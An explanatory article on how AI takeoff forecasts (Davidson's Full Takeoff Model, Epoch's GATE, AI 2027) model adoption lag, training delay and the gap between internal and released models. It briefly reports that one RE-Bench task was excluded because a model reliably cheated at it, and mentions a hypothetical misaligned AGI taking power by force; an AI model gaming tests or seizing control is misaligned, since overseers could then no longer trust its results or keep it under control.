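# How AI takeoff forecasts treat the delay between AI capability and faster research

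## From benchmark scores to faster research

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Quantitative forecasts of takeoff are based on a feedback loop in which AI systems help improve AI software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capability. Better software produces more capable systems, which improve the software faster still. To predict the timing of takeoff, forecasters usually start from a measure of what AI systems can do, such as a benchmark score, and convert it into an estimate of how much faster research will go.

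High benchmark scores lead to faster research through several steps. A system that scores well on a benchmark can do some share of the real work of researchers at an AI company. The company then has to use the system for those tasks. If this saves enough time, research speeds up, and its findings go into better models, which score higher and restart the cycle. Forecasters who infer the speedup directly from the score are still making an assumption about the steps in between, often that they take no time.

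*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each step between AI capability and faster research separately. It treats benchmark results only as a leading indicator, uses staff surveys and time records to measure how much researchers rely on AI, and tracks progress through the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Benchmarks are not enough because nobody knows how directly gains on them turn into productivity once a company has to fit the tools into its existing work. Most benchmarks also cover software engineering, which is only part of AI research, since someone still has to choose the ideas, supervise the experiments and interpret the results.

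### RE-Bench and the time horizon

Takeoff forecasts often use two measures. One is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, each about eight hours of work for a human expert. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, says the tasks resemble what engineers at AI companies commonly do, such as writing scripts to train models or making existing code run faster. The score is continuous, so there is always room to improve. The median human score rose from 0.12 after two hours to 0.66 after eight.

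RE-Bench is easier than real research in that participants can run the scoring function at any time to see whether their last change helped. AI agents (models that act on their own with software tools) ran it 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts ran it 3.4 times an hour. Research inside a company rarely comes with such a function. Lifland and Jurkovic add that real projects involve much larger codebases, several interdependent pieces of work, and skills specific to the company.

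The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It expresses ability as a length of task, in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks that take people anything from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran each AI agent about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to the results:

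p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter.

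A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Since May 2026 the page has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable models.

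### From ability to use

The time ratings come mostly from people who were new to the code, whereas a laboratory's staff know their own code. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, so having an AI do it would save the maintainer less time than the two-hour rating suggests.

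A 50% success rate is too low for delegating work whose errors are serious or hard to spot, and some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, as METR (2026) pointed out in a note on the limits of the time horizon. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. To estimate a speedup from a time horizon, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work by hand.

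Companies publish figures on AI use. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This is a large amount of AI labour, but the figure measures only input. Some of that labour may go into work that nobody would have thought worth a person's time, so the figure alone does not show the gain in research.

That gain is the *research speedup*, which forecasters also call uplift or the AI R&D progress multiplier. It is how many times faster AI software improves with AI assistance than without. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it by comparing a company that uses AI in its research with the same company without any AI from after 2024, holding computing power roughly fixed in both. If the company without the newer AI needs three weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the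 research speedup is 3.

*Coding uplift*, the speedup of software engineering alone, is larger, because researchers who can write code almost instantly must still wait for experiments to run, discuss what the results mean and decide what to try next. As an illustration, Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might make algorithms improve only about 15% faster, because the computing power for experiments has not grown.

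The last link leads from faster research to better models. Forecasters often measure progress in models by *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company trains with three times the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen sixfold. Faster research speeds up only the gains in efficiency, since the supply of chips grows at its own pace. Lifland and Jurkovic assume software accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. On that assumption, doubling the pace of software progress makes overall AI progress 1.5 times as fast.

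### Three delays

*Adoption lag* is the time between a system being able to do a research task and the laboratory getting the full benefit. Staff have to learn which work to hand over and how to check the results. The laboratory has to connect the system to its code and computing clusters, and decide what the system may do without approval. A government could also impose a lag. According to Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested legislation that would bar a laboratory from using a newly trained model to develop a more capable one for an initial 60 to 90 days.

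*Training delay* comes later in the sequence, between finding a software improvement and having a trained model that uses it. The research organisation Forethought estimated in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) that training a leading model takes about three months. Better instructions, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model avoid this delay because they work immediately on the model a company already has. Fine-tuning (a short round of further training) may be nearly as quick. Researchers can also keep working while the next model trains, so the delay need not stop other work.

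Adoption lag and training delay both postpone the speedup, but the *internal-public gap* makes the forecast date earlier. This gap is the time by which a company's internal models are ahead of those it has released, and it matters whenever a forecast starts from data on public models, such as METR's published time horizons. The company reached a given score before outsiders could measure it, so the forecaster has to move the date earlier to match.

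The gap between internal use and release has varied widely. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, though competition later pushed companies to release models soon after testing them.

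The gap may grow again. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while a fifth expected public release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that employees of both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release, and the gap never closes for a model that is never released. Patel adds that when progress is faster, a gap of the same length means a larger difference in capability.

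Adoption lag and the internal-public gap can overlap. Suppose a laboratory starts using a model on 1 March, needs three months to get the full benefit, and releases the model on 1 July. The full speedup arrives on 1 June, a month before anyone outside can test the model. A forecaster who ignored both delays would date the full speedup to 1 July, one month late. A forecaster who ignored only the gap would add three months to the release date and predict 1 October, four months late.

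Some evidence suggests that part of the benefit comes before release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Sottiaux wrote that having the company's Astra model early raised productivity enough to bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's account of the company's own product, and it concerns product plans more than research.

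### Delay and bottleneck

A delay postpones a speedup. A bottleneck limits its size, however long the laboratory waits. The standard way to calculate the limit is Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of parallel computers. Suppose a piece of research used to take one unit of time, and AI now does a fraction f of that work so fast that its duration no longer matters. The remaining 1 − f takes as long as before. The whole job therefore takes 1 − f, and

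speedup = 1/(1 − f)

Forecasters call f, the share of the work that is automated, the *automation fraction*. Automating 50% of the work gives a speedup of at most 2, and automating 90% gives at most 10. Going from 90% to 99% raises that limit from 10 to 100, so automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating the first few. If the AI is only k times faster than people at its share, the speedup is 1/((1 − f) + f/k). For example, an AI that does 90% of the work ten times faster than people gives a speedup of about 5.3.

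The calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A laboratory with abundant coding labour could change that mix, for example by choosing projects that need more code and fewer large experiments, or by catching errors before an experiment wastes computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on such adjustments in their estimates. One of the main differences between forecasting models is how far they assume researchers can replace slow tasks with fast ones.

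A delay and a bottleneck can look the same at any one moment. A laboratory with a research speedup of 1.5 may have fully adopted its AI and found that people must still do two thirds of the work, or it may be halfway through adopting a system that will eventually give it a speedup of 3. Watching the laboratory use the same model for some months would help to tell these cases apart, because the speedup would keep rising only in the second. This test is hard to run because laboratories replace their models so often.

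The distinction is also less clear when a delay recurs in every cycle. A cycle might consist of twelve months of research, then three of training, then two of adoption. If research becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, the cycle shrinks from 17 months to 6.2, making it about 2.7 times faster overall. The five months of delay from training and adoption now take up most of the cycle, and they limit how fast it can get unless the company shortens them too.

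### Where a model can hold a lag

The simplest way to include an adoption lag is as a parameter that sets the number of months between AI gaining an ability and research speeding up. Anyone who disagrees with the number can change it and see how the forecast dates change. Lifland and Jurkovic list adoption lag among the slowdowns to add after their main calculation.

The definition of a milestone can also include the lag. The same system may qualify as "an AI that can do all of a laboratory's coding" some months before it qualifies as "an AI that has taken over all of a laboratory's coding". If the milestone requires actual use, the time to reach it already includes the lag, and the speedup can begin on the day the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the effect of an AI coder on the condition that it "existed and were integrated" into the research process. A forecaster who combines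 the speedup from an integrated system with a starting date from a test of ability implicitly assumes no lag.

The remaining way is to calibrate the link between capability and speedup against speedups that laboratories have already experienced. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, for instance, puts the automation fraction for January 2026 between 0.25 and 0.5, which by Amdahl's law means a speedup between 1.33 and 2. One suggestion is to get such figures by asking laboratory staff how much AI helps them now. Their answers would reflect how they actually use the tools, including any lag, so adding a separate lag would count it twice.

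Calibration accounts for the lag correctly only if the lag stays the same relative to the pace of progress. Suppose adoption takes six months and effective compute doubles every six months. The laboratory's working habits are then one doubling behind its best model, and the calibrated curve includes that one doubling of lag. If effective compute later doubles every two months and adoption still takes six, the laboratory is three doublings behind, and the curve will show a speedup the laboratory has not yet reached.

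## Two economic growth models: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 with his *Takeoff speeds report*. The model applies to AI an idea from growth economics, that research makes an economy more productive and a more productive economy can pay for more research. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released a related model of the world economy, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). Both models use effective compute to calculate how many tasks AI can do.

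Neither model has a parameter for adoption lag in AI research. Davidson included part of the lag in the definition of the milestones. GATE has several frictions that slow automation across the economy, but none delays the use of AI in AI research.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson built on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation training artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take. Davidson defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do practically all the cognitive tasks people do. Davidson's median guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, some 300 billion times less.

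Better algorithms and cheaper chips close part of this distance, so Davidson measures a training run by its effective compute:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software multiplier

The software multiplier measures how efficient current algorithms are relative to those of 2020. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up. In one of Davidson's examples, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each, so effective compute grows at 110% a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

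Cotra's report extrapolated these trends without letting AI affect them, but in Davidson's model AI speeds them up, because each increase in effective compute raises the share of tasks that AI can do. Davidson sets the effective compute needed for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the amount needed for 100%, then interpolates between them. The best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP, AI would reach 20% at 10^32. If the tasks in between were spread evenly, each tenfold increase in effective compute would add another 20 percentage points.

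Davidson weights tasks by the wages people earned doing them in 2020. He models the share of automated tasks separately for AI research, where it rises earlier than in the wider economy. He expects AI to suit research tasks well, partly because there is so much code to learn from, and expects researchers to automate their own work early.

An AI that can do a task still needs enough chips to replace the people doing it. If people write a billion emails a day, copies of the AI must write more than a billion of equal quality before everyone can move to other work. Those people then take up tasks that AI cannot yet do, so replacing them there takes more copies.

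The next step combines the work done on different tasks into a single quantity of labour. Simply adding up the hours would ignore bottlenecks. Both models use a constant elasticity of substitution function, a standard tool in growth economics. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, write it as:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), taken over all tasks i from 0 to 1

Tᵢ is the combined human and AI labour on task i, and T is the combined labour across tasks. The number ρ determines how well extra labour on one task can make up for a shortage on another. When ρ is negative, the tasks depend on one another, and those with too little labour limit T.

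Suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and the people who used to do them spread themselves over the rest. The formula then gives an increase in combined labour of (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1). If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, ρ goes to minus infinity and the expression becomes 1/(1 − f), which is Amdahl's law. If people stay at their old tasks and become idle when AI takes over, the increase is only (1 − f)^(1/ρ). With GATE's default of ρ = −0.65, the results are:

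| Share of tasks automated | Amdahl's law | People move to the remaining tasks | People stay where they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 346 | 35 |

These increases are in labour, and research speeds up by less. Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on the amount of research and each improvement is harder to find than the last. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the input to research in the Full Takeoff Model depends on the share of tasks automated, the computing power that runs the AI workers and the computing power for experiments. Progress in software and hardware then raises effective compute, which lets AI automate a larger share of tasks, and the cycle repeats. Investment also rises as AI becomes more valuable.

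### The published results

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, simplify the model by calculating the length of takeoff, from 20% to 100% automation, as the gap between those two levels divided by the speed of crossing it. With a median gap of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, slightly below the best guess of four, and a speed of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts about three years. It lasts half a year in the aggressive case, which has a gap of one order of magnitude, and 16 years in the conservative case, which has a gap of eight. Davidson put about 40% on takeoff lasting more than five years.

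The speed of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year depends on an assumed research speedup. Over the previous decade, more spending had added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper computing 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. For the takeoff period, Davidson lowered the contribution of spending to 0.3, because budgets and the supply of chips have limits, and doubled the other two to 0.2 and 0.8. The doubling amounts to assuming that research is, on average, twice as fast between 20% and 100% automation.

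Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. The gap cannot exceed the distance from existing systems to AGI, which was about 12 orders of magnitude at the time. Humans are far more capable than animals with somewhat smaller brains, which suggests a small gap. But AI's abilities are uneven, and it may be able to do a fifth of all tasks long before it can do the hardest ones, which suggests a large gap.

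Practical obstacles to early adoption can postpone takeoff and also make it faster once it begins. Automating just 20% of a job is hard, so AI may have to become quite capable before companies find partial automation worthwhile. Davidson counts this as a reason to expect a small gap. For a given difficulty of AGI, a smaller gap makes takeoff shorter and AGI later, because earlier systems do less to speed up research. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

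### What "readily" means

All of these milestones refer to AI that can "readily" perform a task. In Davidson's report, an AI meets this standard only if the necessary engineering and changes to workflows are profitable and "could be done within 1 year if organisations made it one of their priorities".

The definition therefore allows up to a year of adoption lag after the milestone. Suppose a laboratory finishes training an AI on 1 January 2030, and the AI could take over a fifth of the laboratory's research tasks after nine months of work on tools, permissions and checking procedures. The AI meets the definition on 1 January, and the simulation adds its labour to research from that date if there are enough chips to run it. The laboratory would not get that labour until 1 October, or later if it has other priorities.

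If the preparation would take 18 months, the AI doesn't count, and the milestone is delayed until there is a more capable system that needs less preparation, or better tools. Lags of less than a year, however, have no effect on the simulation. Davidson's slides list "Assumes no lag between developing and deploying AI" among the model's limitations.

Davidson accepted this in the case of AI research because he did not expect regulation or tedious integration work to cause large delays in industries such as AI research and chip manufacturing. The report's forecasts of AI capabilities do include the effect of bottlenecks on research. AI researchers know their own work, have a strong incentive to automate it, and don't have to sell the result to a cautious customer. These are good reasons to expect a shorter lag than in a hospital or a law firm, but they do not show that the lag is close to zero.

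By a rough estimate from the slides' figures, a full year of lag would delay AGI by a little under five months, because spending and human research continue in the meantime. With AI's help, effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year and crosses the gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude in 2.7 years. Without that help, it would grow by 0.8 a year and take 4.4 years. If the help arrives a year late, growth is 0.8 in the first year and 1.3 a year after that, and the crossing takes 3.1 years. The true delay would be longer, because this estimate spreads AI's help evenly, whereas in the simulation it increases as automation proceeds. A laboratory working with year-old assistance would therefore fall further behind towards the end.

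### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and surpass human ability, from *impact takeoff*, how quickly their effect on the world grows. Discussions of takeoff often conflate the two. The time from 20% to 100% of tasks measures capabilities takeoff, since it depends on what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has done so. The report's main measure of impact takeoff is the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. The model produces figures for both, but even its impact figures leave out various possible delays, and Davidson trusts them less than the capabilities figures.

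One of the capability measures is close to the research speedup. Davidson compares the cognitive work that people and AI do together with what the same people would do without any AI developed after 2020, and measures how long this ratio takes to rise from 2 to 10. He counts the work as the number of remote human workers who would add the same value. A ratio of 2 is therefore like having twice the staff, which usually speeds up research by less than a factor of 2.

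One might expect adoption delays always to make impact slower than capability. Davidson points out that they can do the opposite if they shrink as AI improves. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in January 2030 and 100% in January 2033, so that capabilities takeoff lasts three years. If companies need two years to adopt the earlier system and only three months to adopt the later one, the impacts arrive in January 2032 and April 2033. Impact takeoff then lasts 15 months. In general:

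impact takeoff = capabilities takeoff − (lag at the start − lag at the end)

A constant lag delays both dates equally, so the time between them doesn't change. A shrinking lag delays the second date less than the first, which brings them closer together. As an extreme case, Davidson imagines regulations that keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned AGI (one whose goals conflict with those of its developers) takes power by force.

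The argument depends on what causes the lag. A more capable AI can write its own connections to a company's systems, work from vague instructions and make fewer errors that someone has to catch, which should shorten delays from integrating it, instructing it and checking its work. A legally required waiting period would stay the same length, and a laboratory might test a more powerful system for longer because mistakes would be more dangerous. Davidson weakly expected impact takeoff in the wider economy to be slower than capability takeoff if developers succeed in aligning AGI. He guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of tasks, compared with about three for capabilities. Within AI research, he expected impact to follow capability fairly closely.

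### How GATE works

GATE models the world economy. An imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, divides each year's output between consumption, computer hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides computing power between training AI systems and running them. The planner's aim is to give a representative household the best possible consumption over time. Investment in AI raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, and the planner can invest some of the extra output in AI.

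In GATE, as in Davidson's model, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, between a lower threshold and the amount needed for AGI. The default requirement for AGI is 10^36.5 FLOP, which Erdil and colleagues take from Cotra's report. They assume that 10% of tasks are already automated and that this share stays constant until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP. Full automation takes another 5.9 orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points to the share.

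The treatment of research is quite different. Software efficiency S, the number of effective operations each real operation is worth, grows at the rate

growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

I is annual spending on software research, φ sets how much harder ideas become to find, λ sets how much extra spending helps, and θ is a constant that matches the formula to current progress. The full formula also includes a factor that slows growth as software approaches its maximum efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measure research input only by spending, without tracking human and AI labour separately, partly to keep the model simple and partly because they think spending becomes a better measure as AI replaces researchers.

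At the default λ of 0.14, doubling spending makes software improve only about 10% faster, and doubling the pace of progress takes about 140 times the spending. Erdil and colleagues get 0.14 by multiplying 0.4, an estimate of the returns to human research labour in computer chess, by 0.35, because labour grows less than proportionally with spending. If a laboratory could run more AI researchers without bidding up their wages, the second factor would move closer to 1. At 1, λ would be 0.4, and doubling the pace would take less than six times the spending. Users can change λ before a run, but it then stays fixed however capable the AI becomes.

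In GATE, therefore, AI's ability to do research does not directly speed up research. If AI became able to do every research task, software would improve no faster until the planner spent more on it. The equations that Erdil and colleagues published divide only the production of goods and services into tasks that are automated one by one. The AI Futures Project, however, describes GATE as dividing AI research this way, as Davidson's model does.

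Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar problem in *Comments from Ryan*, a review written for Epoch. After about three hours with the paper, Greenblatt could not tell how the model accounted for AI systems speeding up research as they become faster and more capable. Greenblatt also found no discussion of how much computing power goes to research experiments, and believed they used more of it than either training or useful work for customers. Greenblatt praised the treatment of how automation earns money and pays for new chip factories. This treatment is the main advantage over Davidson's model, but it matters less for a takeoff driven by software inside one company.

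### Which frictions GATE includes

Some frictions are always present. The faster the planner expands the stock of chips, the more each additional chip costs, because the supply chain cannot grow quickly. Erdil and colleagues base the timescale on chip factories, which typically start production 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction begins. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year, and the heat they give off ultimately limits how many there can be. Expanding ordinary capital quickly also raises costs, but less steeply. These frictions affect how soon the economy has the equipment, but not how soon people start using an AI they already have.

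Users can switch on three more frictions:

- **No labour reallocation.** By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to tasks it cannot do. In the alternative they never move.
- **Uncertain investors.** By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually do everything. With this option the planner considers several possible ceilings. For example, the planner might give a 50% chance that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80% and a 20% chance that it will go all the way. Once automation passes one half, the planner drops the lowest ceiling, and the other two chances rise to 60% and 40%.
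- **An R&D wedge.** Companies receive only part of the benefit of their research, since competitors copy it, so they spend less on it than would be best for society. The default wedge makes the planner value research spending at an eighth of its true amount.

Only the R&D wedge acts on AI research, and it reduces the amount of research without delaying the use of AI in it. If the wedge led the planner to spend an eighth as much on software, the formula above implies that software would improve about 25% more slowly. Uncertainty affects how much the planner builds, because the planner postpones investment until the evidence is clearer. The planner still puts AI to work on a task as soon as AI can do it and enough computing power is available.

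According to Epoch AI's documentation, switching these options on makes the results less dramatic. Uncertainty makes investment, automation and growth less aggressive, the R&D wedge lowers the path of hardware and software efficiency, and immobile workers strengthen the bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot do. Erdil and colleagues give the direction of each effect but not how many years it delays full automation, and they leave an analysis of which parameters matter most to future work. In Epoch's experience, the most influential parameters are the compute required for AGI, the size of the gap and the returns to research.

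Erdil and colleagues say that labour reallocation usually has only a modest effect on the path of output. In the earlier table, immobility cuts the increase in labour at 90% automation from 346-fold to 35-fold, but this bottleneck is short-lived when automation advances quickly. Without reallocation, combined labour still rises 346-fold once automation reaches about 98%. At GATE's defaults, going from 90% to 98% takes half an order of magnitude more effective compute. Training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year over the decade before Davidson's slides, so at that pace even complete immobility would delay the 346-fold increase by about six months.

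GATE's default simulation advances in one-year steps, so it could not easily represent a lag of a few months. The model also has no training delay, because Erdil and colleagues treat training as a single run that grows continuously. They justify this by noting that developers can use early versions of a model while training continues, and that the most recent computing power makes up most of the total when budgets grow exponentially.

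### AGI dates with newer inputs

With the settings Davidson chose in 2023, the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had reported that updated inputs move the model's median forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters.

The GATE date needs more caution. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), notes that with the default settings the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, and calls this unrealistic. Actual spending on AI computing in 2024 was about $200 billion, a hundredth of that. The planner invests this much because the model assumes that the eventual returns are certain and that no shareholders or lenders need to be persuaded. With realistic spending and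 no other changes, the date would be later. It would be earlier if AGI requires less than the assumed 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure that comes from a comparison with biology. Epoch does not present the results as its own forecast and recommends using the model to study general patterns.

Updating the inputs moved Davidson's date by roughly a decade, whereas adding a year of adoption lag to the slides' figures makes a difference of only about five months. However, the omitted lag matters more when progress is faster. If a laboratory takes a year to adopt its systems, the AI it uses in its work is behind its best AI by a quarter of Davidson's gap when effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and by half the gap when it grows by two.

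## AI 2027's forecast of when a superhuman coder arrives

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, the leading American AI company automates its coding in March 2027, and about a year later AI is far better than people at practically all mental work. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote their supplement to explain why March 2027 was a plausible date for automated coding. Davidson and Epoch calculated from effective compute how many tasks AI can do. Lifland and Jurkovic instead start from the RE-Bench benchmark and estimate how much more AI must improve after mastering it to do a laboratory's real coding.

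AI 2027 forecasts when a company will have a *superhuman coder* (SC), an AI that can do any coding task involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers. The AI does not have to choose which experiments to run. A company reaches the milestone when it could run such a system, even if its staff have not yet handed over any work.

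Lifland puts most weight on a method called benchmarks-and-gaps. Using it, Lifland got a median date of December 2028 and Jurkovic got a median in 2027. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch used the same method with their own estimates and got a median of 2032. Lifland's 80% interval, the range with an 80% chance of containing the date, ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. The year 2027 was among the most likely single years in all these forecasts, though only Jurkovic's median fell in that year.

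### Beyond a top score on RE-Bench

The method begins with the date when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, which Lifland and Jurkovic define as reaching a score of 1.5. That score beats about 95% of human attempts and roughly matches the best human given eight hours per task. The best AI score in early 2025 was about 0.6. They left out two of the seven tasks, one because an AI could succeed at it by luck and the other because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

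AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming that scores would level off at around 2. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026. The simulation uses a date range from each forecaster, informed by the curve, rather than this date itself. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% chance that the date would fall between September 2025 and January 2031, while Jurkovic's range ended in November 2026.

After saturation, the AI still has to cross a series of gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the forecasters could add the gaps together. They measured them in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate:

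| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month, at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of 500,000 lines instead of 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
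| Specialisation | The company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many copies as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Only the first gap and the cost-and-speed gap have much data behind them. For the first, Lifland expected an AI that saturates RE-Bench to manage tasks of about two and a half hours with 80% reliability. Reaching tasks of two to four working weeks would take another five or six doublings of the time horizon, or 15 to 18 months at about three months per doubling.

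Lifland based the cost and speed estimate on the falling price of running models at a given level of performance. In December 2025 he acknowledged a mistake in that reasoning. Correct calculations from the same data would have given about 8 months on one trend and about 23 months on another, instead of the forecast's 6.9 months.

The forecasters disagreed most about the gap for feedback loops, which exists because real work rarely comes with a scoring function like RE-Bench's. Jurkovic looked at METR's results on "messier" tasks, which are closer to real work. On tasks under an hour, the best AI success rate on messier work matched the rate models had reached on tidier work 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the difference was seven months. Jurkovic still estimated the gap at three months, partly because an AI that can already complete long projects in large codebases would have had to learn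 to cope with poor feedback.

Later evidence favours a larger gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times longer. On tasks chosen at random from an AI company's internal work, the horizon is shorter still than on METR's. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, or 13 months if each doubling takes three months. This comparison is rough because the easily checked tasks and METR's differ in other ways too, but 13 months is closer to FutureSearch's figure than to Lifland's or Jurkovic's.

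The list of gaps may also be incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027* raises the objection that people are poor at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. It also offers a reply, that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real coding ability. The row for other gaps allows for some surprises, but the size of that allowance is a guess.

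### The time-horizon method

Lifland and Jurkovic also made a simpler forecast by extending METR's trend until it reached a time horizon long enough for a superhuman coder. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of six weeks, while Lifland thought it would need one of ten years, mainly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work that the other method lists as separate gaps.

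Going from 15 minutes to ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year, takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months. But both forecasters gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth would be *superexponential*, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the 16 doublings take only 37 months. Making the system fast and cheap enough takes another four months, on the median estimate. Lifland's median date by this method was August 2027, 16 months earlier than with benchmarks-and-gaps.

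### Converting progress into dates

Both methods produce a number of months of progress at the 2024 rate. The calendar time is shorter because AI speeds up research along the way. Because Lifland and Jurkovic assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, a research speedup of m gives

rate of progress = (1 + m)/2

AI 2027 forecasts that software progress will be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 when AI saturates RE-Bench. For the superhuman coder, it uses median research speedups of 5.5 (Jurkovic) and 8.5 (Lifland), based on the companion takeoff forecast. At 8.5, AI progresses 4.75 times as fast as in 2024, so one calendar month closes as much of the remaining gap as nearly five months would at the 2024 pace.

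For each day it models, the simulation calculates the fraction of the gap AI has crossed, looks up the speedup for that fraction, and adds the day's progress. If no superhuman coder has arrived by 2029, it halves the growth of computing power and the contribution of human researchers, because companies could not keep increasing investment so quickly.

The result depends on how the speedup rises between its starting value m₀ and its final value m₁. When AI has crossed a fraction x of the gap, Lifland intended the speedup to be

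m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^x

This formula applies steady percentage growth to the *extra* speed that AI provides, so going from 10% extra to 20% takes as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. The code instead applied steady growth to the whole speedup:

m = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^x

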